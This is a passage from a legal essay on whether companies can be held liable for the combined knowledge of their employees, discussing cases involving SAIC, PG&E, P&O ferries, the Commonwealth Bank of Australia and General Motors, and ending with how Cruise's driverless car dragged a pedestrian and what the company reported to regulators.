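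Both calculations assume that anyone who knows two facts also sees what follows from them. The events of 2012 give this some support, because the electrical engineer worked out why the airbags were failing within a day of the first visit to the salvage yard. But he was already investigating airbag failures, so he knew what kind of fact to look for. In 2004 the two facts were scattered among many others about the company's cars, and nobody had a reason to compare those two.

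Anyone who read the whole file would also have found mistakes, such as the closed 2001 report that the weak plunger had been fixed, and would have had to decide what to trust. The instruction, however, adds up what employees know and leaves out what they wrongly believe.

The meeting of 27 July 2011 fits the rule less well. By the end of it, the investigations manager had seen both the slipping key and the crash readings, but as far as anyone knows he did not connect them. If he didn't, the rule would credit the company with an insight that none of its employees had yet had. If he did, ordinary imputation of his knowledge to the company would have been enough.

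Even if prosecutors had shown that GM knew earlier, they would still have had to prove wilfulness. A jury might have found flagrant indifference in the decision to drop the cheap change to the key, although GM could have pointed to its inquiries and committee reviews. The investigations manager's order about the word "stall" was more deliberate, but a court would have had to combine his purpose with other people's knowledge to treat the order as hiding the airbag danger. Bownes did not have to combine them in Bank of New England because, if Wong was telling the truth, Murphy had both the knowledge and the purpose.

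## Science Applications International and Pacific Gas and Electric: the limits courts have set

In a 2008 civil fraud trial, the US government asked a jury to add together what a company's employees knew, as the Bank of New England jury had done. The defendant, Science Applications International, was a scientific and engineering contractor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear materials, had hired it in 1992 to advise on a possible national standard for recycling radioactive materials. The standard would determine how contaminated a material could be and still be sold without restrictions.

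An adviser who also worked for recyclers would have an interest in the answer. The contract therefore barred the company from consulting work that might create a conflict of interest, unless the NRC approved the work in writing. The company also had to disclose any conflict it discovered later. It certified that it had no conflicts each time the two sides modified the contract, and again in a follow-on contract in 1999.

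At an NRC meeting that October, a member of the public alleged that the company was also working for businesses with a stake in the standard. As with the General Motors switch, an outsider had pointed out the problem first. When the NRC asked, the company disclosed contracts with British Nuclear Fuels and Bechtel Jacobs, which were working on the clean-up of a Department of Energy site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a project that involved recycling radioactive material. The NRC ordered the company to stop work.

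The government then sued under the False Claims Act. It alleged that an employee had pasted material from a report for the NRC into one for Bechtel Jacobs. It also pointed to Gerald Motl, a vice president who had worked on the NRC contract while serving on the board of a trade association that advocated national standards for recycling radioactive metal.

The company said it had reasonably believed there was no conflict, because the NRC doesn't license work at Department of Energy sites. The jury disagreed and found that the company had knowingly made 60 false claims for payment and 17 false statements. The law required tripling the damages of nearly $2 million, and civil penalties brought the total to about $6.5 million. The same jury awarded $78 for breach of contract, which doesn't depend on what the company knew.

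### The "collective pool of information"

The trial judge had told the jurors that there were two ways they could find that the company had acted knowingly. The first was to find that at least one employee had known of a conflict that contradicted the company's claims, or had been reckless or deliberately ignorant about it. The second was to combine everything that employees had learned on the job into "one collective pool of information" and find that the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims.

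This helped the government more than the 1987 instruction helped the bank's prosecutors, who also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully. The False Claims Act requires only knowledge, so employees' pooled knowledge could be enough to establish the required state of mind.

An appeals court threw out the fraud verdict and ordered a new trial. Tatel (2010), in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, explained that Congress had defined "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. The pool instruction added what he called "a type of loose constructive knowledge". It allowed the jury to find against the company even if jurors believed that nobody there knew of both the NRC contract and the other clients, or was reckless in not knowing. The jury could also have done so even if the company had taken reasonable steps to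 look for conflicts. Borrowing a phrase from Judge Shedd's opinion in the Westinghouse case, Tatel objected that a plaintiff could prove fraud by piecing together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who had never been in contact.

He also objected that the pool didn't distinguish between what officers knew and what potentially thousands of ordinary employees knew. A pool makes large companies the easiest to convict, since every new employee adds to what the company "knows". Judge Bownes had worried in 1987 that large companies would be the hardest to convict if courts could not combine employees' knowledge.

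Tatel gave the example of a contractor that agrees to supply the government with 91-octane gasoline, knowingly delivers 87-octane and sends invoices that state only the quantity. He thought these invoices would plainly be false claims, as long as the octane rating was a material part of the deal. The case changes if the depot staff know the fuel is 87-octane but think this is what the customer ordered, and the billing office knows the contract but never sees the fuel tests. A court that combined the employees' knowledge would find fraud. Under Tatel's ruling, this is only a breach of contract, unless someone avoided finding out or the company was reckless in not checking.

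The government argued that the jury could have reached the same verdict without the instruction. Tatel agreed that the evidence was strong enough for that. Some employees who knew about the company's obligations to the NRC also knew about its other clients, and several acknowledged at trial that British Nuclear Fuels intended to sell recycled Oak Ridge material, which NRC rules would then cover. But he couldn't tell whether the jury had relied on the instruction. His ruling against the doctrine, like the 1987 ruling in its favour, therefore came in a case where ordinary imputation might have been enough. The dispute went back to the trial court, where the government alleged five undisclosed conflicts, according to a later opinion in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*.

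### When a company's structure keeps it from learning

Tatel also answered the argument that companies could escape liability by dividing up what their employees know. He said Congress had already dealt with this problem through the rules on deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, since a plaintiff could use the contractor's structure to prove either.

The opinion doesn't settle whether a plaintiff must also identify someone who chose not to know. On a narrow reading, someone must have built or kept the structure in order to avoid knowing. Steve Solow, a defence lawyer and former prosecutor, favours a similar rule for criminal cases. He argues in *What Does A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* (2016) that if an employee deliberately compartmentalized information, prosecutors can charge the company based on that employee's act, without combining what different employees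 knew.

On a broader reading, a structure can be so poor that relying on it is reckless, no matter who is responsible for it. This reading fits Tatel's wording better. He wrote that the jury could have looked at the actions of employees or at the company's "systems and structure" and concluded that the company itself had been reckless. Recklessness doesn't require a purpose. Even so, it would not be enough for the plaintiff to show that the facts were scattered. Useful evidence would show whether anyone compared new clients with existing contracts, whether staff followed the procedure, and whether it had failed before.

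This approach also avoids some of the problems Diamantis sees in current doctrines. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, he argues that they either treat none of a company's information as knowledge or risk treating all of it as knowledge.

If a court applied Tatel's test to General Motors' conduct before 2012, the result would be uncertain. A jury could see the reused part number and the safety meetings without notes as signs that the company was run recklessly. But the company could point to its committee of engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle. If the court could instead pool what employees knew, it would not need to settle this argument, because together they knew enough by late 2004.

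### Fraud on investors and a newspaper's unread files

A similar problem arises when investors sue over a company's public statements, which many people may help to prepare. Several courts have required at least one individual with a guilty mind in such cases or in other civil fraud suits. *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind* (Crudo and Schalkwyk, 2017) cites a Florida federal court that refused in 2000 to infer fraudulent intent at DuPont from "disconnected facts known by different agents". In a 1988 case against Standard & Poor's, a New York court accepted that a company may be charged with its employees' collective knowledge, but held that it could not have a culpable state of mind that no single employee had.

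Some appeals courts have been more open to arguments about collective knowledge at the start of a securities lawsuit, when investors must describe the fraud before they can demand the company's internal documents. According to Nyquist and colleagues, a 2005 decision in a case against the tyre maker Bridgestone recognized a form of "collective scienter". In a 2013 case against Kid Brands, another appeals court explained that the doctrine would let investors raise an inference of guilt against a company without raising one against an individual, but it declined to say whether it accepted the doctrine.

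This may be less radical than it sounds. A company might announce something so plainly false that someone senior must have known, even though an outsider can't yet tell who. The investors would then be alleging that someone they couldn't name was guilty. That is very different from a claim based on fragmented knowledge in the strict sense, which alleges that the company was guilty although nobody in it was.

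Courts don't always distinguish the two. In a 1986 fraud case against a gas pipeline company, a federal judge in Louisiana said he had to find that an employee had intended to defraud. Crudo and Schalkwyk point out that he then found fraud because the company had been blind to "obvious truths", without discussing any particular employee's intent.

Solow relies on an older case, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the newspaper had published a false advertisement that stories in its own files contradicted. The Supreme Court held that the stories did not prove the newspaper knew the advertisement was false. The plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for publishing it knew. Solow takes this as a rejection of collective knowledge. The case seems to better support a narrower point, that a company doesn't know something merely because it is in a file. It was also a libel case,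 in which the court had special reasons to protect the press. Still, the narrower point would help General Motors argue that it didn't know what was in the unread Wisconsin police report.

### The San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010 a natural gas pipeline ruptured and caught fire in San Bruno, near San Francisco. It killed eight people and, according to Courthouse News, levelled 38 homes. Solow puts the number of injured at 58, and NBC Bay Area at 66. The pipeline belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to northern California. Federal investigators found that PG&E's records described the pipe as seamless although it had a welded seam, so they would have misled anyone who used them to judge the risk.

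Federal law requires pipeline operators to keep accurate records, look for threats to their pipelines and give priority to the most dangerous ones. In July 2014 federal prosecutors charged PG&E with 27 violations of these rules and with obstructing the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the explosion. They charged no individuals.

PG&E asked Judge Thelton Henderson to dismiss the indictment because a prosecutor had told the grand jury that the company could wilfully break the law through its employees' actions, even if no individual did so. PG&E argued that no court had combined employees' intent in this way. According to a motion that Solow quotes, the prosecutors wanted to "aggregate the innocent conduct of (unnamed) employees to manufacture a corporate criminal".

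Henderson rejected this argument in December 2015, writing that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to add up innocent pieces of information. He followed Judge Dalton's decision about the sick truck driver because both cases involved an affirmative duty, meaning a duty to act. He held that if employees' knowledge "demonstrates a failure to discharge that duty", the company can be said to have wilfully disregarded it.

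The ruling attracted attention because it came close to accepting collective intent. But a judge can dismiss an indictment for a mistake in the grand jury proceedings only if the mistake harmed the defendant, so Henderson could let the case proceed without deciding that a trial jury should hear the same instruction. He dismissed some of the counts, and 11 pipeline charges eventually went to the jury with the obstruction charge.

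### What the trial jury had to find

Lawyers disagree about what Henderson told the trial jury. According to Nyquist and colleagues, his July 2016 instruction allowed jurors to find that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. Solow, writing soon after the verdict, reported that jurors could find wilfulness on the basis that the company had a legal duty, and called the conviction the first in decades based on collective intent. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) also described the conviction as based on "Corporate Collective Knowledge".

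Nyquist and colleagues are more convincing, because they cite the order by date and the instruction by number. Solow's version resembles the earlier ruling on the grand jury, and he may have assumed that Henderson repeated it. Solow may still be right that jurors could combine employees' knowledge. They could have done so to decide what PG&E knew, and then looked for one employee who had wilfully broken the rules. If so, PG&E's conviction is closer to the Bank of New England's than to one based on collective intent.

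On 9 August 2016 the jury convicted PG&E of obstruction and five of the 11 pipeline charges. In *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said the company had known its records were inaccurate or incomplete and had wilfully failed to deal with the problem.

PG&E asked Henderson to overturn the verdict for lack of evidence, and he refused that November. According to EHSCity's *Judge upholds PG&E's convictions on pipeline safety violations*, he said the jury could believe that PG&E had deliberately chosen the cheapest way to inspect old pipelines. The company knew that this method, which checked for external corrosion, could not detect internal problems. Jurors could also conclude that employees were "motivated to cut corners to save money", perhaps because their pay depended partly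 on the company's results.

On this evidence, the pipeline violations look more like chosen ignorance than fragmented knowledge. Inspectors who use a method that can't detect a certain kind of defect will never have to report one. In the General Motors case before 2012, by contrast, the crash records pointed to the key, but the people who had them didn't see why.

The obstruction was a form of concealment. During its investigation, the NTSB received a PG&E policy on pipelines with possible manufacturing faults. The policy treated a pipeline as high-risk only if its pressure had risen more than 10 percent above the permitted maximum, which violated federal law, according to Courthouse News. In April 2011, PG&E wrote to the NTSB that the document was an unapproved draft sent by mistake, but prosecutors said the company had followed the policy since 2009. An employee who sent such a letter in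 good faith would have been in the same position as employee A with the false certificate, but the jury found that PG&E had intended to obstruct the investigation.

Brian Stretch, the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco, said the verdict reflected "the choices and priorities set at the top" and not the work of employees in the field. He charged nobody at the top, which is odd if that is right. One possible explanation is that evidence can persuade a jury that some manager acted wilfully without proving beyond reasonable doubt which one. Requiring that some employee be guilty protects a company less if the prosecution never has to name that employee.

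PG&E's criminal penalty was small. The company had faced a possible fine of $562 million, but prosecutors stopped seeking it four days into the jury's deliberations without explaining why, Design World reported, which left a maximum of $500,000 per count. In January 2017 Henderson fined the company $3 million and put it on probation for five years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Petition for Summons for Offender Under Supervision*. He also ordered an outside monitor, 10,000 hours of community service and up to $3 million of advertising to tell the public about the crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. California's utility regulator had already imposed a $1.6 billion penalty, more than 500 times the criminal fine, without a criminal court's finding of wilfulness.

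### Why a duty to act makes knowledge easier to add up

Most crimes consist of doing something the law forbids, so a court can ask what the person who did it was thinking. When a company fails to do something the law requires, there may be no such person. A pipeline operator can break its own legal duty to correct a record without anyone deciding to leave it uncorrected, if each employee leaves the job to somebody else.

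Pipeline law goes further, because it requires operators to gather information and use it. If one office knows that the pressure in a pipeline rose too high and another knows that the same pipeline has a suspect weld, the operator can hardly excuse itself by saying that the offices didn't share this information, since the law required it to find such threats. By contrast, a contractor that fails to disclose a conflict of interest because it never compared two lists of clients may have broken its contract, but it hasn't necessarily lied.

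"Wilful" also tends to have a weaker meaning in these regulatory cases. Nyquist and colleagues cite a 1958 decision about truck drivers' hours, under which a company acts wilfully if it intentionally disregards the law or is "plainly indifferent" to it. Crudo and Schalkwyk argue that knowledge is quantitative and can be added up, while intent is qualitative, so several innocent intentions can't make a guilty one. That seems right for an intention to deceive, but it is less obvious for indifference, which a company may show through many small decisions, such as choosing not to respond to an audit or fund a repair.

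Relying on collective knowledge risks turning negligence into a felony. A duty shows what a company should have done, and employees' combined knowledge may show that it failed, but neither shows that anyone chose to let it fail. Read alone, Henderson's sentence about wilful disregard might cover a company whose staff had made honest mistakes in their records. Nyquist and colleagues point out that in the cases he followed, the facts suggested deliberate disregard rather than just an innocent or negligent mistake. As they describe it, his jury instruction gave PG&E the same protection.

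A prosecution of FedEx in the same court tested whether the reasoning could extend to other crimes. Prosecutors accused the company of conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions, a charge based on what the company did rather than on a duty it neglected. In April 2016 the judge cited Henderson's ruling and refused to dismiss the charges over similar grand jury instructions. Crudo and Schalkwyk took this as the first use of collective intent in a criminal case outside regulation. Nyquist and colleagues doubt that the ruling relied on collective intent, since the judge found that FedEx had not shown that the instructions endorsed it, and the prosecutors seem to have understood the instructions as dealing only with knowledge. The case ended before the judge had to instruct a trial jury.

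General Motors also had an affirmative duty to report safety defects, but breaching it carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors couldn't charge a wilful breach as they did with PG&E. Even with such a penalty, Henderson's reasoning would have worked badly for the years before 2012. Unlike a pipeline operator's duty to look for danger, which exists before anybody knows of one, GM's duty began only when the company determined that a defect existed. A prosecutor would therefore have had to add up employees' knowledge to show that GM had a duty at all.

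### The Justice Department's retreat

On 9 June 2025 the Justice Department issued guidelines for enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials. Nyquist and colleagues quote an instruction to focus on individuals' crimes and "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". The next day Galeotti, in *Head of Justice Department's Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, summarized this as a direction to avoid "collective knowledge theories". He said the guidelines' principles were not controversial and that the department had heard them many times from lawyers representing clients. He did not repeat the point about collective knowledge when he discussed other kinds of corporate crime.

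In December 2025 Galeotti and Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, went further, telling an anti-corruption conference that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only when they could also charge an individual whose conduct can fairly be imputed to it. Taken literally, this applies to every corporate crime, but the audience was interested in bribery cases, and Galeotti accepted that there might be exceptions. In March 2026 Nyquist and colleagues wrote only that the department "may be" giving collective intent a lower priority, and noted that it had not said so explicitly.

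The department has long wanted to charge individuals. A 2015 memo told prosecutors to identify the people responsible for corporate crimes, and Solow thought the PG&E prosecution already conflicted with the memo's purpose. But asking prosecutors to look for a guilty person is different from telling them to leave the company alone if they can't find one. Under the December statements, the cases against PG&E and General Motors might both have needed an exception.

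In bribery cases, prosecutors probably give up little under the policy, because the person who offers a bribe usually knows what it is for. The policy is also fair to companies, which would otherwise face conviction on weaker proof than individuals do. And since courts have seldom accepted collective intent, arguing it would often have failed anyway.

Applying the policy to safety offences would do more harm. These offences are often failures to act, so prosecutors may find no individual to charge even when the company's failure was serious. A company could then benefit from dividing responsibility so finely that no one person is clearly to blame. Wilful blindness already covers anyone who deliberately divides up information, as Solow would answer, but only if prosecutors can find that person. The divisions at General Motors seem to have developed over years without anyone designing them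 to hide a defect.

The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a Massachusetts appeals court ruled in 2022 that employees' combined knowledge could support a labour-trafficking charge against a company. In 2011, the same court had said prosecutors could use collective knowledge for crimes that require only knowledge, but not for those that require intent or recklessness. Whistleblowers can still bring civil suits under the False Claims Act and point to a company's structure. The time limit for federal charges may also outlast the current administration. Nyquist and colleagues advise companies to stay careful and, above all, to avoid appearing to exploit their silos, because prosecutors might treat that as intentional.

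## The Herald of Free Enterprise and the British and Australian alternatives

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The UK government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the death toll at 193, five more than the official inquiry had confirmed when it reported in September 1987.

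The assistant bosun was supposed to close the doors, but he was asleep in his cabin and missed the call to stations. The bosun, who supervised the deck crew, was the last man on the car deck, and he didn't think it was his duty to close the doors or check that anyone was there to do it. The chief officer was responsible for making sure the doors were secure, but in practice he only checked that someone was at the controls. Company instructions also required him to be on the bridge before sailing, and he left the car deck believing he had seen the assistant bosun coming to close the doors.

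The master couldn't see the doors from the bridge. Under standing orders, he could assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem. He could therefore take the absence of a report as a sign that all was well, even though a crew member who had overslept couldn't report a problem.

Nobody on the bridge knew the doors were open, so there was no knowledge of that fact to combine. But the company's managers had warnings that ships could sail with their doors open. In 1983 a sister ship had left Dover that way after its assistant bosun fell asleep, and there had been other cases. In 1985 a captain asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. One manager responded by asking whether the crew needed a light to tell them that the storekeeper was awake and sober. The company fitted the lights to its other ships within days of the disaster.

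Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, blamed the crew members and everyone in management, from the directors to the junior superintendents. He wrote that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness". The managers' refusal to install the lights resembles chosen ignorance, since the lights would have shown the bridge crew whether the doors were closed. But the managers seem to have trusted the crew to close the doors, and there is no sign that they wanted to avoid knowing whether it did.

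### Why a company needed a guilty leader

An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing, and prosecutors eventually brought manslaughter charges. Douglas, in *Master or Servant*, counts eight defendants: the ferry's owner, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven people ranging from the assistant bosun to directors.

The company first argued that only a human being could commit manslaughter. According to *P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd*, the company pointed out that no English court was known to have convicted a company of the crime, but accepted that a company could have a criminal state of mind. Judge Turner ruled that the prosecution could go ahead.

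It still had to satisfy the identification rule, under which a company was guilty only if someone senior enough to embody it was guilty. Judges called such a person the company's "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 shipping case. The rule was a step towards holding companies responsible. In 1886 Lord Bramwell had thought it "impossible that a corporation can have malice or motive", as Justice Edelman recalled in the Federal Court of Australia's *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016). But the rule was much narrower than the American rule of respondeat superior, under which a company can be liable for the acts of employees as junior as a dispatcher or a teller.

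The ferry prosecution failed in 1990 because prosecutors had to prove that at least one person senior enough to embody the company was personally guilty of manslaughter. The crew members whose mistakes were most obvious were too junior, and each of the directors and managers bore only part of the blame for a system that many people had run.

A manslaughter prosecution failed under the same rule after seven people died in a train crash at Southall, in west London, in 1997. Judge Scott Baker held that to convict the train company, prosecutors had to prove that an individual was guilty of manslaughter, according to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary of *R v Great Western Trains Co* (1999). The Attorney General then put two questions to the Court of Appeal, which Lord Justice Rose set out in *Attorney General's Reference No 2/1999* (2000). The first was whether a defendant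 could be convicted of manslaughter by gross negligence without evidence of their state of mind, and the second concerned non-human defendants, such as companies.

The judges answered yes to the first question. But according to LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference (No.2 of 1999)* (2000), they held that a company could not be guilty unless the evidence established that an identified human being was guilty of the same crime.

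These answers fit together awkwardly. The usual objection to adding people's faults together is that, as Mr Justice Devlin said in a 1951 fraud case, one "innocent state of mind" added to another does not make a dishonest one. This is persuasive for fraud, where someone has to be lying. But if a jury can find gross negligence by comparing what a defendant did with what it should have done, combining several employees' failures doesn't require inventing a state of mind that none of them had. The judges' refusal to combine failures therefore seems to rest on the identification rule itself and not on Devlin's objection.

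The identification rule would have posed little risk to General Motors before 2012, since nobody senior is known to have understood the whole danger. Prosecutors might have struggled even after that, because the chief executive apparently learned of the switch too late and a court might have decided that the safety director was not senior enough. The vice president who acted as "Executive Champion" was a better candidate, but prosecutors would have had to prove that he committed a crime himself.

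A more flexible version of the rule would have helped them. In the *Meridian* case of 1995, an investment company's chief investment officer, Mr Koo, had bought enough shares in a public company to trigger a duty under New Zealand law to disclose them. His employer argued that only its board was its directing mind. Lord Hoffmann held that whose knowledge counts as the company's depends on the wording and purpose of the particular law. The New Zealand law was meant to force immediate disclosure in fast-moving markets, so Koo's knowledge counted as his employer's.

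The five-day deadline for reporting a safety defect also exists to get information out quickly. On Hoffmann's reasoning, a court could have counted the safety director's knowledge as the company's without waiting for three vice presidents to vote. But *Meridian* only changes whose knowledge counts as the company's, and doesn't allow a court to combine what two people know.

### Two bank officers and one mortgage

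An Australian dispute tested whether a court could do that. In November 2009 Marija and Dragutin Kojic, experienced property developers, agreed to pay A$436,161.97 for half of a plot in South Australia. A friend's company was buying the plot for $850,000. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia was lending that company $480,000, secured by a mortgage over the whole plot. The mortgage also secured everything else the company owed the bank, which had approved an overdraft of $500,000.

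Mr Coombe, who had managed the Kojics' accounts since 2002, knew they were paying for a half share, and he arranged the cheque. He did not know that the mortgage secured other debts. Mr Barnden, who looked after the friend's company, knew all about the mortgage. He had also heard that the Kojics wanted a half share, and he told the conveyancer there was no time to put them on the title before the purchase went through. The two bankers never discussed the deal. In 2011 the bank took possession of the land and sold it.

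The Kojics sued under a law against "unconscionable conduct", which covers serious departures from good conscience in business. In *Kojic v Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2016), Judge Mansfield of the Federal Court of Australia found that neither officer had acted improperly. But he also found that he could combine their knowledge, because they had both worked on a single transaction. He held that the bank had acted unconscionably and ordered it to pay $636,796.47.

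Three appeal judges overturned the decision that December. Their first reason was that Mansfield was wrong to find that the bank knew the Kojics did not understand how much the mortgage secured. Neither Coombe nor Barnden knew this, and it didn't follow from their combined knowledge. The couple had experience and a conveyancer, so the bank could assume that somebody had explained the mortgage to them. Judge Dalton had acquitted the trucking company over its driver Nail for a similar reason.

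The judges also held that the officers' knowledge should not have been combined. Edelman could not easily see how a company that acts only through people could behave unconscionably when none of them did. He also asked what the bank should have done differently. The Kojics' lawyer accepted that neither officer had a duty to tell the other what he knew, and suggested that the bank should have had one officer handle the whole transaction. Edelman thought this came close to making the bank liable without fault. Using one officer could also conflict with the bank's other duties, because a bank often has to keep one customer's affairs from staff who deal with another.

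His last point is a useful warning against treating every silo as a defect, but it applies less well to General Motors. The company had no confidentiality reason to keep the engineers who studied the key from learning that the airbags lost power when it turned. It had a better excuse for restricting its lawyers' files on crash victims, although the lawyers could have told engineers which position the key was in without revealing any legal advice.

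The Kojics relied on *Krakowski*, an earlier case about divided knowledge. In 1995 Australia's highest court had found a property company liable for deceit after it sold a shop without disclosing a side agreement that gave the tenant three rent-free months and a large payment. The officer who instructed the company's solicitors said he hadn't thought the agreement mattered to the sale, but a director and a selling agent knew the buyers had based their price on the rent.

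On Edelman's reading, the director and the agent each knew enough to make the company liable, so the case did not add their knowledge together. He thought it did allow a company to be liable when one officer made a false statement honestly and another knew about the statement and knew it was false. An American appeals court had refused to allow this in a securities case against Apple, where it required the officer who made the statement to have the guilty state of mind.

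On Edelman's reading, employee B's company would not be liable for deceit, because B had never heard of the false certificate. The US court in the Westinghouse case was more generous to the plaintiff, partly because it was applying a law on false claims against the government rather than the law of deceit.

Two of the judges in *Kojic* left open whether a court could combine employees' knowledge if one had a duty to inform the other. Chief Justice Allsop thought this might be possible if the employee also had an opportunity to inform the other. Edelman suggested a different exception, for companies whose procedures are meant to keep any individual from knowing too much, or whose managers are reckless about the consequences of those procedures. In such a case, he thought, the fault might lie in failing to pass information on, so a court would not need to combine what employees knew. Judge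 Tatel took a similar approach to Science Applications International.

Allsop's exception offers the best chance of showing that General Motors knew about the danger in 2005. The company had a committee of engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle. If any of them knew that the airbags lost power when the key turned, that person had an opportunity, and arguably a duty, to say so. But the known evidence doesn't show that any member knew this, and an exception based on a duty to speak wouldn't help if the people who knew weren't on the committee.

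### The UK's laws of 2007, 2023 and 2026

The UK Parliament addressed the problem in the ferry case by creating a new offence. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organization is guilty if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and grossly breaches a duty of care, meaning that its conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of it. The way senior managers ran those activities must be a substantial part of the breach, but jurors don't have to find that any of them committed a crime. Jurors may consider whether the organization's attitudes, policies or accepted practices encouraged breaches of safety law or tolerance of them.

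Sheen's findings would have helped prosecutors much more under this law than they did in 1990. A jury could have considered the missing lights, the earlier sailings with open doors and the orders about silence together, as part of how the company ran its ships. Prosecutors would still have had to connect these failings to senior managers, but Sheen had already blamed the directors.

The Act would also shift attention to the years at General Motors that the American charges left out, although the comparison is hypothetical because the Act applies only to deaths in the UK. A jury could consider the decisions of 2005 without asking whether anyone had linked the ignition switch to the airbag failures. The company's neglect of those failures in 2007 would be stronger evidence, because by then it was tracking fatal crashes. In its defence, the company would point to its inquiries and committee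 reviews.

Causation would be harder to prove, because prosecutors would have to link the company's failings to a particular death and the Ion crashes left little data. The Act also doesn't cover misleading a regulator.

Parliament later relaxed the identification rule. The law firm HSF Kramer explains in *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* that since 26 December 2023 a company has been liable for economic crimes such as fraud if a senior manager commits them, even if that manager is not its directing mind. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends this to every crime. According to another firm, Reed Smith, the manager must have been acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the wider rule covers offences committed on or after 29 June 2026.

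A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organization's activities or in deciding how to manage them, according to Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026*. This definition probably covers General Motors' safety director. If he committed a crime by helping to mislead NHTSA, the company would be guilty too. British prosecutors could then reach roughly the same result as American prosecutors did.

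They would have no more success with the earlier years. Under the 2007 Act, a company's liability depends on how it was run rather than on who was guilty, whereas the senior-manager rule only increases the number of people whose guilt counts against the company. If several managers each know one harmless-looking fact, none of them has committed a crime, so under that rule the company hasn't either.

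### Australia's "corporate culture" rule

Australia's federal Criminal Code, passed in 1995, goes further than either British reform. For crimes that require intention, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors can show that the company authorized or permitted the offence by pointing to the conduct of its board or a senior manager, or to its culture. For culture, they can prove either that it encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, in the company as a whole or in the part of it where the events took place.

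This comes close to the theory of systems intentionality, which locates a company's intentions in the systems it runs. The definition covers unwritten habits, so a company with an excellent compliance manual could still be guilty if its staff routinely ignored it.

At General Motors, the evidence of culture would include the safety meetings without notes, the "offline" meetings and the order to keep the word "stall" out of a service bulletin. The order is the strongest evidence because its purpose was to avoid the regulator's attention. The "GM nod" is weaker, since a habit of agreeing to act and then doing nothing may show inefficiency without showing that anyone tolerated breaking the law. Prosecutors would also need to identify an offence that the culture encouraged. For the period before 2012, they would still struggle to show that the duty to report had begun.

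For crimes of negligence, the code lets a court add together the conduct of any number of a company's employees, which the English judges refused to do. The court can find the company negligent by looking at its conduct as a whole, even if no individual was negligent. Evidence of this negligence can include a failure to provide adequate systems for conveying relevant information to the relevant people.

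This provision fits General Motors before 2012 better than any of the rules about knowledge. A court could treat the unannounced change of switch and the unread police report as failures to convey information, without pretending that anyone had understood what the facts meant together. But the provision applies only to crimes for which negligence is enough, so it would not make the same failures fraud or deliberate concealment.

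## Cruise: what a robotaxi company knew and what it told regulators

Nobody at General Motors before 2012 is known to have realized that a slipping key could disable the airbags, so nobody could have warned the regulator. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, the company's self-driving subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, but it couldn't claim the same ignorance, because more than 100 employees had a chance to learn of the dragging by the next morning.

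General Motors had bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79 percent of its parent company, but largely let it run itself. After the crash, the two companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in driverless cars, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

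### How the car misread the crash

A human driver in a Nissan caused the crash at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October by hitting a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at about 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver in the Cruise car's position probably couldn't have avoided hitting her.

The Cruise car's software chose what to do after a collision based on where it registered the impact. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision and to pull over after a side collision. Just before the car hit the woman, the laser sensors it used to locate the impact detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the edge of the lane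 was mislabelled on its map. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on, reaching 7.7 mph.

The car's information was also fragmented. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, the traction control reacted to the resistance of her body, and one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software did not combine these signals to detect that someone was underneath. The car stopped only because the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault. Exponent thought an attentive driver would have realized that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

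### How the news spread overnight

A contractor and a remote operator had evidence of the dragging before the managers who needed it did. The contractor, who was at the scene, saw blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He took more than 100 photographs and videos, but Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting them to the usual Slack channel. He thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. One of the Cruise operators who monitored the cars remotely from Arizona later recalled seeing and hearing "the bumps". Cruise didn't interview the operators until 10 October.

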